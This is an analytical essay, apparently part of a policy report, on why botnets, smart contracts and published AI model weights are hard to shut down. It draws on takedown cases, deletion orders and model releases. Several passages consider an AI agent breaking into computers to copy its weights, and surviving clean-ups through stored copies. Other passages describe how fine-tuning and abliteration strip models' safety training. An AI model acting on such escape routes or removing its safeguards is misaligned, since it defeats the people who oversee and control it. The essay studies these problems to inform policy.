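PlugX is a spying program that has been in use for more than 15 years. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes a version from July 2020 that copies itself between computers through USB drives. By September 2023 its operators had abandoned the address of one of its control servers, and the researchers' company, Sekoia, bought the address for $7. The Record reports that the team expected to find a few thousand infected machines.

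Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted the sinkhole every day. Over six months, 2.5 million addresses from more than 170 countries did so. The daily figure is a much better guide to the size of the botnet, which Aimé and Meslay call small. But that figure leaves out machines that reported only to the worm's three other known control servers, and copies on USB drives that nobody had plugged in.

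Those drives make PlugX very hard to remove. The researchers found that a single reply from the sinkhole could make the worm delete itself from a computer, but it would return the next time someone used an infected drive. They designed a more thorough method that also cleans the drive, but it works only if the drive is plugged in at the time. The FBI later deleted PlugX from thousands of American computers (Schneier on Security, *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, 2025), but it couldn't reach unplugged drives either.

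Sekoia's purchase also showed how easily someone else could have taken over the botnet. SecurityWeek quotes the company's warning that whoever owned the address could send the infected machines any command. A similar takeover happened in 2019, when French police and the antivirus company Avast gained control of the server behind a worm called Retadup and used it to make more than 850,000 copies delete themselves within weeks. In November 2026, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reported that the worm had returned.

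Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* that in 2024 unknown people began registering the domain names that Retadup's operators had once used. The surviving copies contacted the new servers and accepted their commands. Even a copy from 2017 still worked in August 2026. Kaspersky's software blocked attempted Retadup infections on about 15,000 computers in the first nine months of that year. That number is not comparable with the 850,000 copies removed in 2019, so it doesn't show what proportion survived. But even if the clean-up missed few copies, the worm could become useful again once somebody controlled the old names.

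Sality lasted even longer, but its operator never abandoned it. The botnet began in 2003 and had access to as many as a million machines at its peak, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. When American and European authorities disrupted it on August 31, 2026, more than 15,000 machines were still receiving malicious software through it. The machines passed commands to one another, so investigators had no central server to seize. They isolated the machines by feeding them false contact lists, which did not remove the infections. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operator remains at large and may try to rebuild the botnet. Because Sality had someone maintaining it during its 23 years, Conficker's half-life is a better measure of how long a botnet lasts once abandoned.

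### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, had a kill switch. It began spreading on May 12, 2017, reached several hundred thousand computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web domain and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the domain and registered it the same day, without knowing what effect this would have.

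The outbreak slowed sharply. Hutchins did not need to find the infected machines or get permission to change them, because each copy of the worm did the check itself. In terms of the five conditions, the switch had wide reach without location. But it did not reach computers whose networks blocked access to the domain, and people soon released altered copies that ignored the switch.

The switch also left WannaCry on the machines. In December 2018, nineteen months after the outbreak, the security company Kryptos Logic, which ran the domain, was still receiving about 17 million contacts a week from some 630,000 addresses. Those copies were harmless only as long as the domain stayed online. Within days of the outbreak, some attackers had tried to knock it offline with floods of traffic from botnets built on the published Mirai code.

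### Mirai and the publication of code

Three young Americans wrote Mirai and used it to take over home routers, security cameras and video recorders. In September 2016, soon after Mirai knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline, one of them posted its source code on a hacking forum. He apparently hoped that if many people had the code, having a copy would no longer implicate him. All three pleaded guilty in December 2017.

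By then the code no longer depended on them. In November 2016 a British man, Daniel Kaye, had used a modified version in an attack that cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Others adapted the code to infect new types of device, and new variants have appeared every year since. Aisuru, one of the largest botnets of 2025, was based on Mirai's code. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, measured an Aisuru attack at 29.7 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the one against Krebs. A related botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, many of them cheap television boxes.

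Individual Mirai infections were much less durable than Conficker's. Restarting a camera erased the program, although another infected device might reinfect it within minutes. Mirai lasted because people could use its published code to build a new botnet whenever an old one failed. Arresting the three people who wrote it stopped them from running botnets, but others could still use the code.

### Which causes of survival apply to AI models

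The best-known worms are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that lasted. The Witty worm of 2004 mostly wiped itself out within days by damaging the disks of the roughly 12,000 machines it infected. Conficker survived partly because most owners had no reason to notice it. An AI system that caused obvious damage to its owner's computer would probably not last as long as one that harmed strangers without the owner noticing.

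AI models also need far more computing power than worms do. Conficker took up a fraction of a megabyte and ran unnoticed on an ordinary PC. One of the largest open models, with about a terabyte of weights, needs a server with perhaps eight specialised processors to run at a useful speed. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw about ten kilowatts. Almost none of the machines Conficker infected could have run such a model. Somebody could split the model across many home computers, but the connections between them would make it slow. Small models can run on a laptop, so this limit does not apply to them, and developers keep making them more capable.

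Unpatched machines matter less for a large model than they did for the Conficker worm. An agent that could break into computers might copy its own weights to them, but it would need machines powerful enough to run the model, and these are scarcer and usually better guarded than home PCs. If the agent relied on a hosted model instead, it could spread its much smaller control program to ordinary machines, but the model's provider could then cut off all the copies at once unless the agent could switch to another model.

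*Absent owners* are a similar case. Someone who rents a server for tens of dollars an hour will usually notice a program that occupies it, so a large model is unlikely to run for six years through neglect alone. Big organisations that lose track of their servers would be exceptions. Stored weights can survive neglect, because a drive needs no electricity and can sit in a drawer for years, like the USB drives that carry PlugX. The copy of Deskhand that the bank's engineer took home would do nothing there, but a clean-up that looked only for running systems would miss it.

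The point about *copied code* applies almost completely to AI models. If Northgate published Deskhand's weights and then went bankrupt, or its directors went to prison, people could keep using and modifying their copies, as they did with Mirai. The computing power required would limit how many people could run the model, but those who could afford a server could still do so. Mirai also suggests that counting the copies running on one day would be a poor test of whether the model had gone, since anyone who had kept the files could start it again.

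Conficker's half-life of a year and a half is not a good guide to how long AI models would last. Its infections declined as people cleaned, updated or replaced their machines, and the owners had no reason to keep the worm. Somebody who values a model will protect it from a clean-up and copy it to their next machine.

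## Court orders against software that others hold or nobody controls

Cleaning up Conficker depended on the owners of infected computers, who had little reason to act. Since 2011, American courts have let officials act in owners' place by sending commands directly to infected computers. Regulators have also ordered companies to destroy AI models, and the US Treasury has imposed sanctions on a program that nobody can change.

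### Coreflood

Coreflood was malicious software that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the US government seized five of the servers that controlled it and 29 of its domain names. The government used search and seizure warrants to do this and brought a civil suit against 13 unnamed defendants for fraud and illegal interception, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. A federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order in the civil suit.

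The government needed that order because seizing the servers would not have stopped the program, which kept collecting passwords even when it could not reach a server. The order let officials run a substitute server that sent each infected machine in the United States a command to stop running Coreflood. This worked because Coreflood was old and did not verify the source of its commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets do.

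The command stopped Coreflood but left it installed, so whenever someone restarted an infected computer, Coreflood started too, contacted the substitute server and received the command again. Within ten days, daily contacts from infected machines had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States and more than 75 percent abroad, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The command can't explain most of this fall, because machines abroad never received it. Coreflood's operators had also lost the ability to update it, which let antivirus companies catch up, and the last day of the count was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off. Still, the command helped some victims, including a hospital network with 2,000 infected computers, which could investigate the damage without first having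 to stop the loss of data.

The FBI removed Coreflood only from the computers of owners who agreed in writing. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to machines belonging to 24 victims. In June an FBI agent told the court that the substitute server was using too many resources and was no longer needed. He acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on the machines that still had it, but the government would keep the domain names, so the operators could not easily reach those machines or the data they collected.

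### One warrant for many computers

In 2011, prosecutors could not have used a single search warrant to reach infected machines across the country. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, generally limited judges to property in their own districts, of which there are 94. The Justice Department asked for a change in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). The department argued that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in every district and that nobody could coordinate 94 simultaneous warrants.

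The change took effect in 2016 as Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It lets one magistrate judge authorise officers to search computers remotely, and to seize or copy information on them, inside or outside the judge's district. The investigation must concern the federal offence of damaging computers without authorisation, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. Officers normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, although a court can let them delay this. They have given notice by posting on the FBI's website and asking internet providers to tell their customers.

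The rule covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention deleting. Prosecutors treat the malicious program as a tool of the crime, which they may seize, and have described deleting it as a form of seizure. The owners of the infected computers usually don't know about the warrant application, so nobody is there to argue against this reading.

The rule applies only if someone has damaged the computers, which would limit its use against AI. If an agent built on Deskhand broke into thousands of computers and installed itself, one warrant could probably cover all those in the United States. But if thousands of hobbyists downloaded Deskhand from a public page, the rule would not apply, however dangerous the model was, because nobody would have damaged their computers.

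### Emotet and Qakbot

The Emotet botnet spread through email and installed other criminals' programs, including ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of its servers. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

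Foreign police replaced a file on one of the servers. When infected machines fetched their next update, they downloaded the police file, which changed their encryption keys and directed them to servers the police controlled. Emotet remained on the machines, but its operators could no longer communicate with it. The FBI obtained Rule 41 warrants in case a court decided that it and the foreign police were acting jointly.

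By February 19, after three warrants, the file had reached about 2,000 American computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). That was fewer than one in twenty of those the police had identified. A computer could receive the file only if it was on and contacted the right server. Owners may also have already cleaned or replaced some of the rest. The FBI applied for a fourth warrant. On April 25, German police sent out a module that uninstalled Emotet from infected devices, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021).

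Emotet returned in November 2021. *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (The Record, 2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Microsoft had obtained a court order against TrickBot in 2020. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes emails that the revived botnet sent on November 15. The police had uninstalled old copies of Emotet, but its operators still had the code and a partner who could distribute it.

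In August 2023 the FBI went further with Qakbot, a botnet that also gave ransomware gangs access to computers. Investigators had got into its administrators' computers and obtained its encryption keys. In an application for a Rule 41 warrant, the US Department of Justice (2023) described how the FBI would use them:

1. Some infected machines relayed messages for the rest. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands to replace the relay software, locking the administrators out.
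2. It would instruct the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server.
3. Infected machines checked for instructions every one to four minutes. The FBI server would tell them to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot.

The FBI had identified about 700,000 infected computers, 200,000 of them in the United States. When the government announced the operation on August 29, it had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of these computers, Krebs on Security (2023) reports. This early count doesn't show how many the FBI eventually cleaned. The authorities also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The uninstaller left behind any ransomware or other malware that Qakbot had already installed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

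Accounts of what happened next differ. The journalist Jessica Lyons wrote that the botnet was back three months later. An indictment unsealed in May 2025 alleges that Qakbot's leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, and his associates switched to methods that did not need a botnet, flooding companies with spam and then tricking employees into giving them access. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* dates the latest of these attacks to January 2025. Both accounts could be right if the revived botnet stayed small. Either way, if the allegations are true, the people behind Qakbot continued their attacks after the software was removed.

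### PlugX

Sekoia had taken over a control server for the PlugX worm. SecurityWeek reports that the company was concerned about the legal implications of sending the worm's self-delete command and left the decision to the authorities in each affected country.

French police gained access to the server, and the FBI tested the worm's self-delete command to make sure it did not affect legitimate files. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine successive warrants between August and the end of 2024. When the last one expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

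It is hard to know what proportion that was. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one machine can use many addresses. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an FBI agent wrote in December that numerous American computers still had the worm and that the FBI was cleaning them at a steady rate. A rate falling towards zero would have suggested that few reachable machines were left.

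Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that a wider campaign in ten countries sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly eleven per address. Probably either many of the addresses belonged to networks with several infected machines, or the same machines were repeatedly reinfected with the worm from USB drives.

### Why these takedowns don't give a success rate

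Emotet returned after its takedown, but Coreflood apparently did not. A success rate calculated from famous cases like these would mean little, because they are not a random sample. In a court filing about a later botnet, Avalanche, the US Department of Justice cited Coreflood, GameoverZeus and Dridex as earlier successes. Prosecutors asking a judge for an order have good reason to choose precedents that went well.

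Investigators also tend to act when they have found a way in. Coreflood accepted commands from anyone, the FBI had Qakbot's keys, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Without such an opening, investigators would usually have had nothing to ask a court for, and nobody publishes a list of the botnets that lacked one. But the known cases are not selected only for success, since Emotet is famous partly because it came back.

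The cases also differ in what counts as success. In 2022 the US government disrupted Cyclops Blink, a botnet that it attributed to Russian military intelligence, by removing malicious software from the devices that controlled the network. It left thousands of other infected devices untouched, so whether the operation succeeded depends on whether the aim was to cut the operators off or to remove every copy. A meaningful success rate would require a list of all the botnets that investigators considered acting against, each judged by the same measure over the same follow-up period. The famous cases can still show that a court-authorised stop is possible and what made it possible.

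### Orders to delete AI models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. These orders come closer than the botnet cases to permanently shutting down an AI system.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about its face recognition feature, which was on by default for most of them, and used images from their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. A settlement that the FTC finalised in May 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the users' facial data and to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion.

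The FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, dealt with copies held by others. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had falsely flagged thousands of customers. The order banned the company for five years from using such technology for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, confirm this under oath, and instruct third parties that had received the images to delete them and anything built from them. The order did not bind those third parties, though Rite Aid could demand that they delete their copies and ask for confirmation, much as Northgate could write to the bank about its copy of Deskhand.

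A sworn statement is a reasonable safeguard when the company is known, has assets and employs people who could go to prison for lying. But it is weak evidence that no copy survives, because the executive who signs it may not know about a backup or a copy of the weights that an engineer took home. An inspector could also miss those copies.

Deleting a model also doesn't stop its developer from building another. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the Ever users' data. This was a fair outcome, because the FTC objected to how the company had obtained the data. But if a model's abilities are themselves dangerous, a replacement with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The FTC would also need a different legal basis to order the deletion of a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

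Copyright law may become another route to such orders. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that these counted as copies even though they existed only as patterns in the weights. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement but did not order it to destroy the models. Complying could still be difficult, because removing a song from a model's weights is harder than deleting a file. The decision was open to appeal.

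A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. If Getty had won on this point, it might have obtained an order against Stability AI, but people around the world had already downloaded the weights, and they were not parties to the case.

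### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of *smart contracts*, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, and after that nobody could alter or remove them.

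In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The Treasury relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Like the 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, the sanctions were an attempt to stop software with a law written for other purposes.

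The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. Its website went offline, the code-sharing site GitHub removed its code, and some companies that process blockchain transactions refused to handle its traffic. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept running. In March 2024 Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that North Korea's hackers were using them again.

Six users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. On November 26, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the unchangeable contracts, so they were not property. The judges also rejected the Treasury's arguments that the programs were legal contracts or services,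 because a contract needs at least two parties and a service needs somebody to perform it. They acknowledged that this left harmful technology outside the sanctions law, but said changing the law was up to Congress.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The following month, a federal district court in Texas declared them unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Prosecutors had more success against the software's developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Neither conviction affected the contracts.

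The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably not protect published AI models. Someone with a copy of Deskhand on their drive controls that copy and can keep others from using it, so a court could treat it as property and order its owner to hand it over. The court would have trouble finding thousands of owners, whereas everyone knew where the Tornado Cash contracts were. The sanctions are more useful for showing what governments can do without reaching the software. The Treasury put pressure on websites and other intermediaries, which made Tornado Cash harder to use for a time, mostly for people who wanted to obey the law.

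### The EU's termination requirement for smart contracts

The EU has tried to prevent the same problem in one narrow area. Article 36 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. For example, a tractor maker might use one to release data to an insurer whenever the insurer pays. The business that sells an application using such a contract, or deploys the contract for others, must make sure that there is a way to end its continued operation and that the program includes functions to reset, stop or interrupt it. The business must also provide for archiving the contract's data and code, so that someone can later check what the contract did.

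Developers would break this rule if they gave up control of such a contract the way Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of theirs. The article doesn't apply to Tornado Cash itself, which does not carry out data-sharing agreements. If the article did apply, a regulator could fine the developers but could not restore the control they had given up. The requirement therefore has to take effect before anyone deploys the contract.

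A termination function also gives users a reason to trust a smart contract less. Whoever controls the function could misuse it or lose it to a thief, and some people use smart contracts precisely because no company or government can interfere with them. The European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules.

### How the cases meet the five conditions

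| Condition | Botnets | Deleted models | Tornado Cash | Contracts under Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Infected machines reveal their addresses when they ask for instructions | The company knows where its main copies are | Anyone can look up the contracts | The business knows which contracts it deployed |
| Authority | A court order, but usually a separate one in each country | The FTC, if the company broke consumer protection law | The Treasury, until the courts ruled against it | The business can use the function itself |
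| Reach | Machines that are online and accept the command | The company's own copies | None | The whole contract, if the function works |
| Consequences | Small, since few owners want the program | The company loses its investment | Lawful users lose a way to keep payments private | Data sharing stops |
| Permanence | Operators can build a new botnet | The company can train a new model | The contracts never stopped | The business can deploy a new contract |

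Legal authority had limited value on its own. The Treasury had it, at least on paper, for more than two years without stopping the contracts. In the botnet cases, legal authority worked once investigators also had the technical means to use it.

Police had that means because the criminals' programs took instructions from servers that police could take over. A file of model weights doesn't contact any server. If Northgate had published Deskhand and a court ordered the removal of every copy, officers would have no such server to take over. They would have to find each computer and search it in person or break into it remotely.

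The botnet cases were also unusually easy for judges because the owners of the infected computers would lose nothing they valued. The Coreflood order let owners opt out and keep the program, but it is hard to imagine why anyone would. A shop that relied on its copy of Deskhand would have good reason to oppose an order to delete it. The shop could argue that it had obtained the copy lawfully and that its own use had harmed no one, and a court would have to answer those arguments before letting officials access the shop's computers.

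## Published model weights after release

A developer cannot make a model private again after publishing its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes the weights of its own models, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

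### How weights spread

Suppose Northgate publishes Deskhand's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Northgate can undo the release by deleting the page only until someone finishes downloading the weights, which doesn't take long even for a very large model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection.

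Anyone with a copy of the weights can *mirror* them, which means uploading them somewhere else, such as a new page on the same site, another site, or a peer-to-peer network. In such a network, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to turn off.

Many people also *fine-tune* their copies by training them further on their own examples. The furniture shop might use its old complaints to make Deskhand better at handling new ones. A criminal might train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, have repeatedly undone a model's safety training. The best defences held for only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them. Even thousands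 of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The shop could also weaken Deskhand's safeguards by accident, because training on harmless examples sometimes has that effect.

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run without needing that skill themselves.

*Merging* combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging the corresponding numbers in two fine-tuned versions of Deskhand. Deleting either version afterwards does not affect the merged model.

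*Compression* reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, usually by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 141 billion weights takes up about 282 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per weight. At four bits it takes up about 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive desktop computer, but the model usually becomes slightly less accurate. Compression also changes the file, so a site that searched only for exact copies of the original would miss the compressed version.

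*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people can run a model after its weights are published: their own computers, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But a specialist host knows which models it runs, so a developer or government could ask it to monitor a model or stop running it.

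| Stage | What Northgate can do | What a hosting site can do | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first download | Delete the page | Delete the page or restrict who can download | Order either of them to withhold the model |
| Mirroring | Ask sites to remove copies | Remove copies and close accounts | Order sites within its jurisdiction to remove copies |
| Fine-tuning and merging | Object, if the licence forbids it | Remove versions that break the site's rules | Prosecute people who make or share illegal versions |
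| Compression | Object, if the licence forbids it | Search for altered copies as well as exact ones | Order sites to remove altered copies |
| Use through a hosting company | Ask the company to stop | Stop running the model | Order the company to stop |
| Use on a private computer | Offer a corrected version | Nothing | Seize the computer, if it can find it |

The state's powers in the table depend on its having suitable laws, and the American kill-switch bill would miss many published models.

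Better tracing could help hosting sites identify copies of a model. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and others for putting an identifying mark in the weights before release. Some marks show up in the model's behaviour, so an investigator could test for them through a chatbot without seeing the weights. But none of these methods would locate a copy that someone used only at home.

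### Meta's attempt to contain LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers, approving them case by case. Early the next month, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the model through a peer-to-peer network. CyberScoop reported that several such links were soon available. Meta did not deny the leak, and Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company appeared to be sending takedown requests.

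In one of these requests, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a single project called llama-dl. Meta also said that all or most of the copies other users had made of the project infringed its copyright, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network. But GitHub had no control over the peer-to-peer networks. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that the leak had made LLaMA "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

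*DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), a reply to Meta's takedown notice, argued that nobody could hold copyright in LLaMA, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. If courts accepted this argument, a developer whose weights had leaked would lose a quick way of getting websites to remove them.

Meta soon had less reason to pursue the copies. In July 2023 it published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for the public to download.

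### Withdrawing a model released under an open licence

A developer that deliberately publishes a model may give up even the copyright claim that Meta used. On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably allows anyone to copy and redistribute the work. The people who shared it therefore appear to have acted lawfully.

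OctoAI, a model-hosting company, had started offering WizardLM-2 at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then tested the model itself and reported the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The testing addressed part of Microsoft's concern, but a developer that withdraws a model cannot count on others to finish its safety checks. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, one of the re-uploaded copies, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, recorded 9,808 downloads in a month.

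According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company published VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in several voices, on August 25, 2025. It removed the code for generating speech on September 5, after finding that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft left a link to the weights of a smaller version but disabled the online demonstration, which it could do because it controlled the service.

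Other users quickly reposted what Microsoft had removed. About a week later, a copy of the large version uploaded by the user aoi-ot had 18,200 downloads. AEmotion Studio restored the missing code in another mirror, *VibeVoice*, using a version that other users maintained, and noted that the original open licence still applied. In August 2026, Hugging Face also hosted Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a conversion that makes the large model easier to use with standard software.

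### A new page on the same site

On August 29, 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, a database that developers used to train image generators, and had identified this older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. However, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still available.

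By September 7, volunteers had put a copy on a new page of the same site. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listed 2.36 million downloads for it in November 2025. Many probably came from people with lawful uses, and some from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. But Runway had not made the model hard to find, since anyone who wanted it for abuse could search the same site.

Hosting sites sometimes remove models on their own initiative. Civitai, a site for image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users moved some of Civitai's models to Hugging Face with a batch-upload program, and 404 Media counted more than 5,000 there in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Even if all of these were among the deleted models, they would be only about a tenth of the total. Civitai's decision may therefore have made most of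 the models harder to get, although nobody knows how many people kept private copies or moved them elsewhere.

### Removing access without removing the weights

In autumn 2025, Google stopped offering Gemma, its family of open-weight models, through AI Studio, a website for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had complained that Gemma invented criminal allegations against her. VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* reports that Google said it acted "to prevent confusion" and kept Gemma available through its API. Google did not try to withdraw the weights.

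Blackburn was not satisfied. She pointed out in a letter that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Removing Gemma from one website would not stop them. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure more likely counts downloads than people.

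Blackburn was right about the limits of what Google had done, but her letter then told Google to shut its AI models down "completely until you can control them". Google could do that with Gemini, which it hosts. It could also stop supplying new copies of Gemma, but the demand assumed that it could shut down existing copies too, which Blackburn herself had said were outside its control.

### A rollback and an irreversible release

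Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, and users did not have to install anything.

In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had then found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and taken down the old one, but it could not have changed the copies people already had. Anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept it.

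The comparison is about what a developer can do after finding a fault, and it does not show that gpt-oss-120b was dangerous. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it to be as harmful as possible, and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Rolling back a hosted model also does not undo the harm the faulty version has already done to people.

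Their paper's larger argument is that developers have few reliable safeguards for weights they no longer control. Someone running a downloaded model can turn off any filters supplied with it, and nobody monitors how they use it. The paper sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to make safeguards survive further training and how to test thousands of modified models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has given some of the most durable results, but a model trained this way may still use such material if someone supplies it in a document.

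### Counting copies and modified versions

Nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist. Download counts include repeat downloads by the same person and leave out copies that people share directly, so they are better for comparing the popularity of models than for estimating how many machines have a copy.

Hosting sites can count the modified versions on their own pages, but not those that people made privately. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it can no longer refuse requests. The tenfold increase reflects how much easier the method has become, but it does not measure harm, since one original can have many abliterated versions and some have few users.

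Licences do little to slow this. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload modified versions do not reliably carry over the original model's restrictions on use. Someone who downloads one may never learn that Northgate prohibited what they plan to do with it.

A published model can also fall out of use, which limits its harm even if copies survive. WizardLM-2's monthly downloads in July 2026 were about one three-hundredth of those that Casper and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120b. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still getting millions of downloads three years after its first release, so a developer cannot rely on users losing interest. Someone who wants a model for a particular crime may use an old one even if a better one exists.

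How much a government gains by stopping a hosted model depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. That summer, Andrew Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open-weight models had "almost caught up". Ng, a prominent AI researcher, was arguing against restrictions on open models, and his remark is a general impression rather than a measurement.

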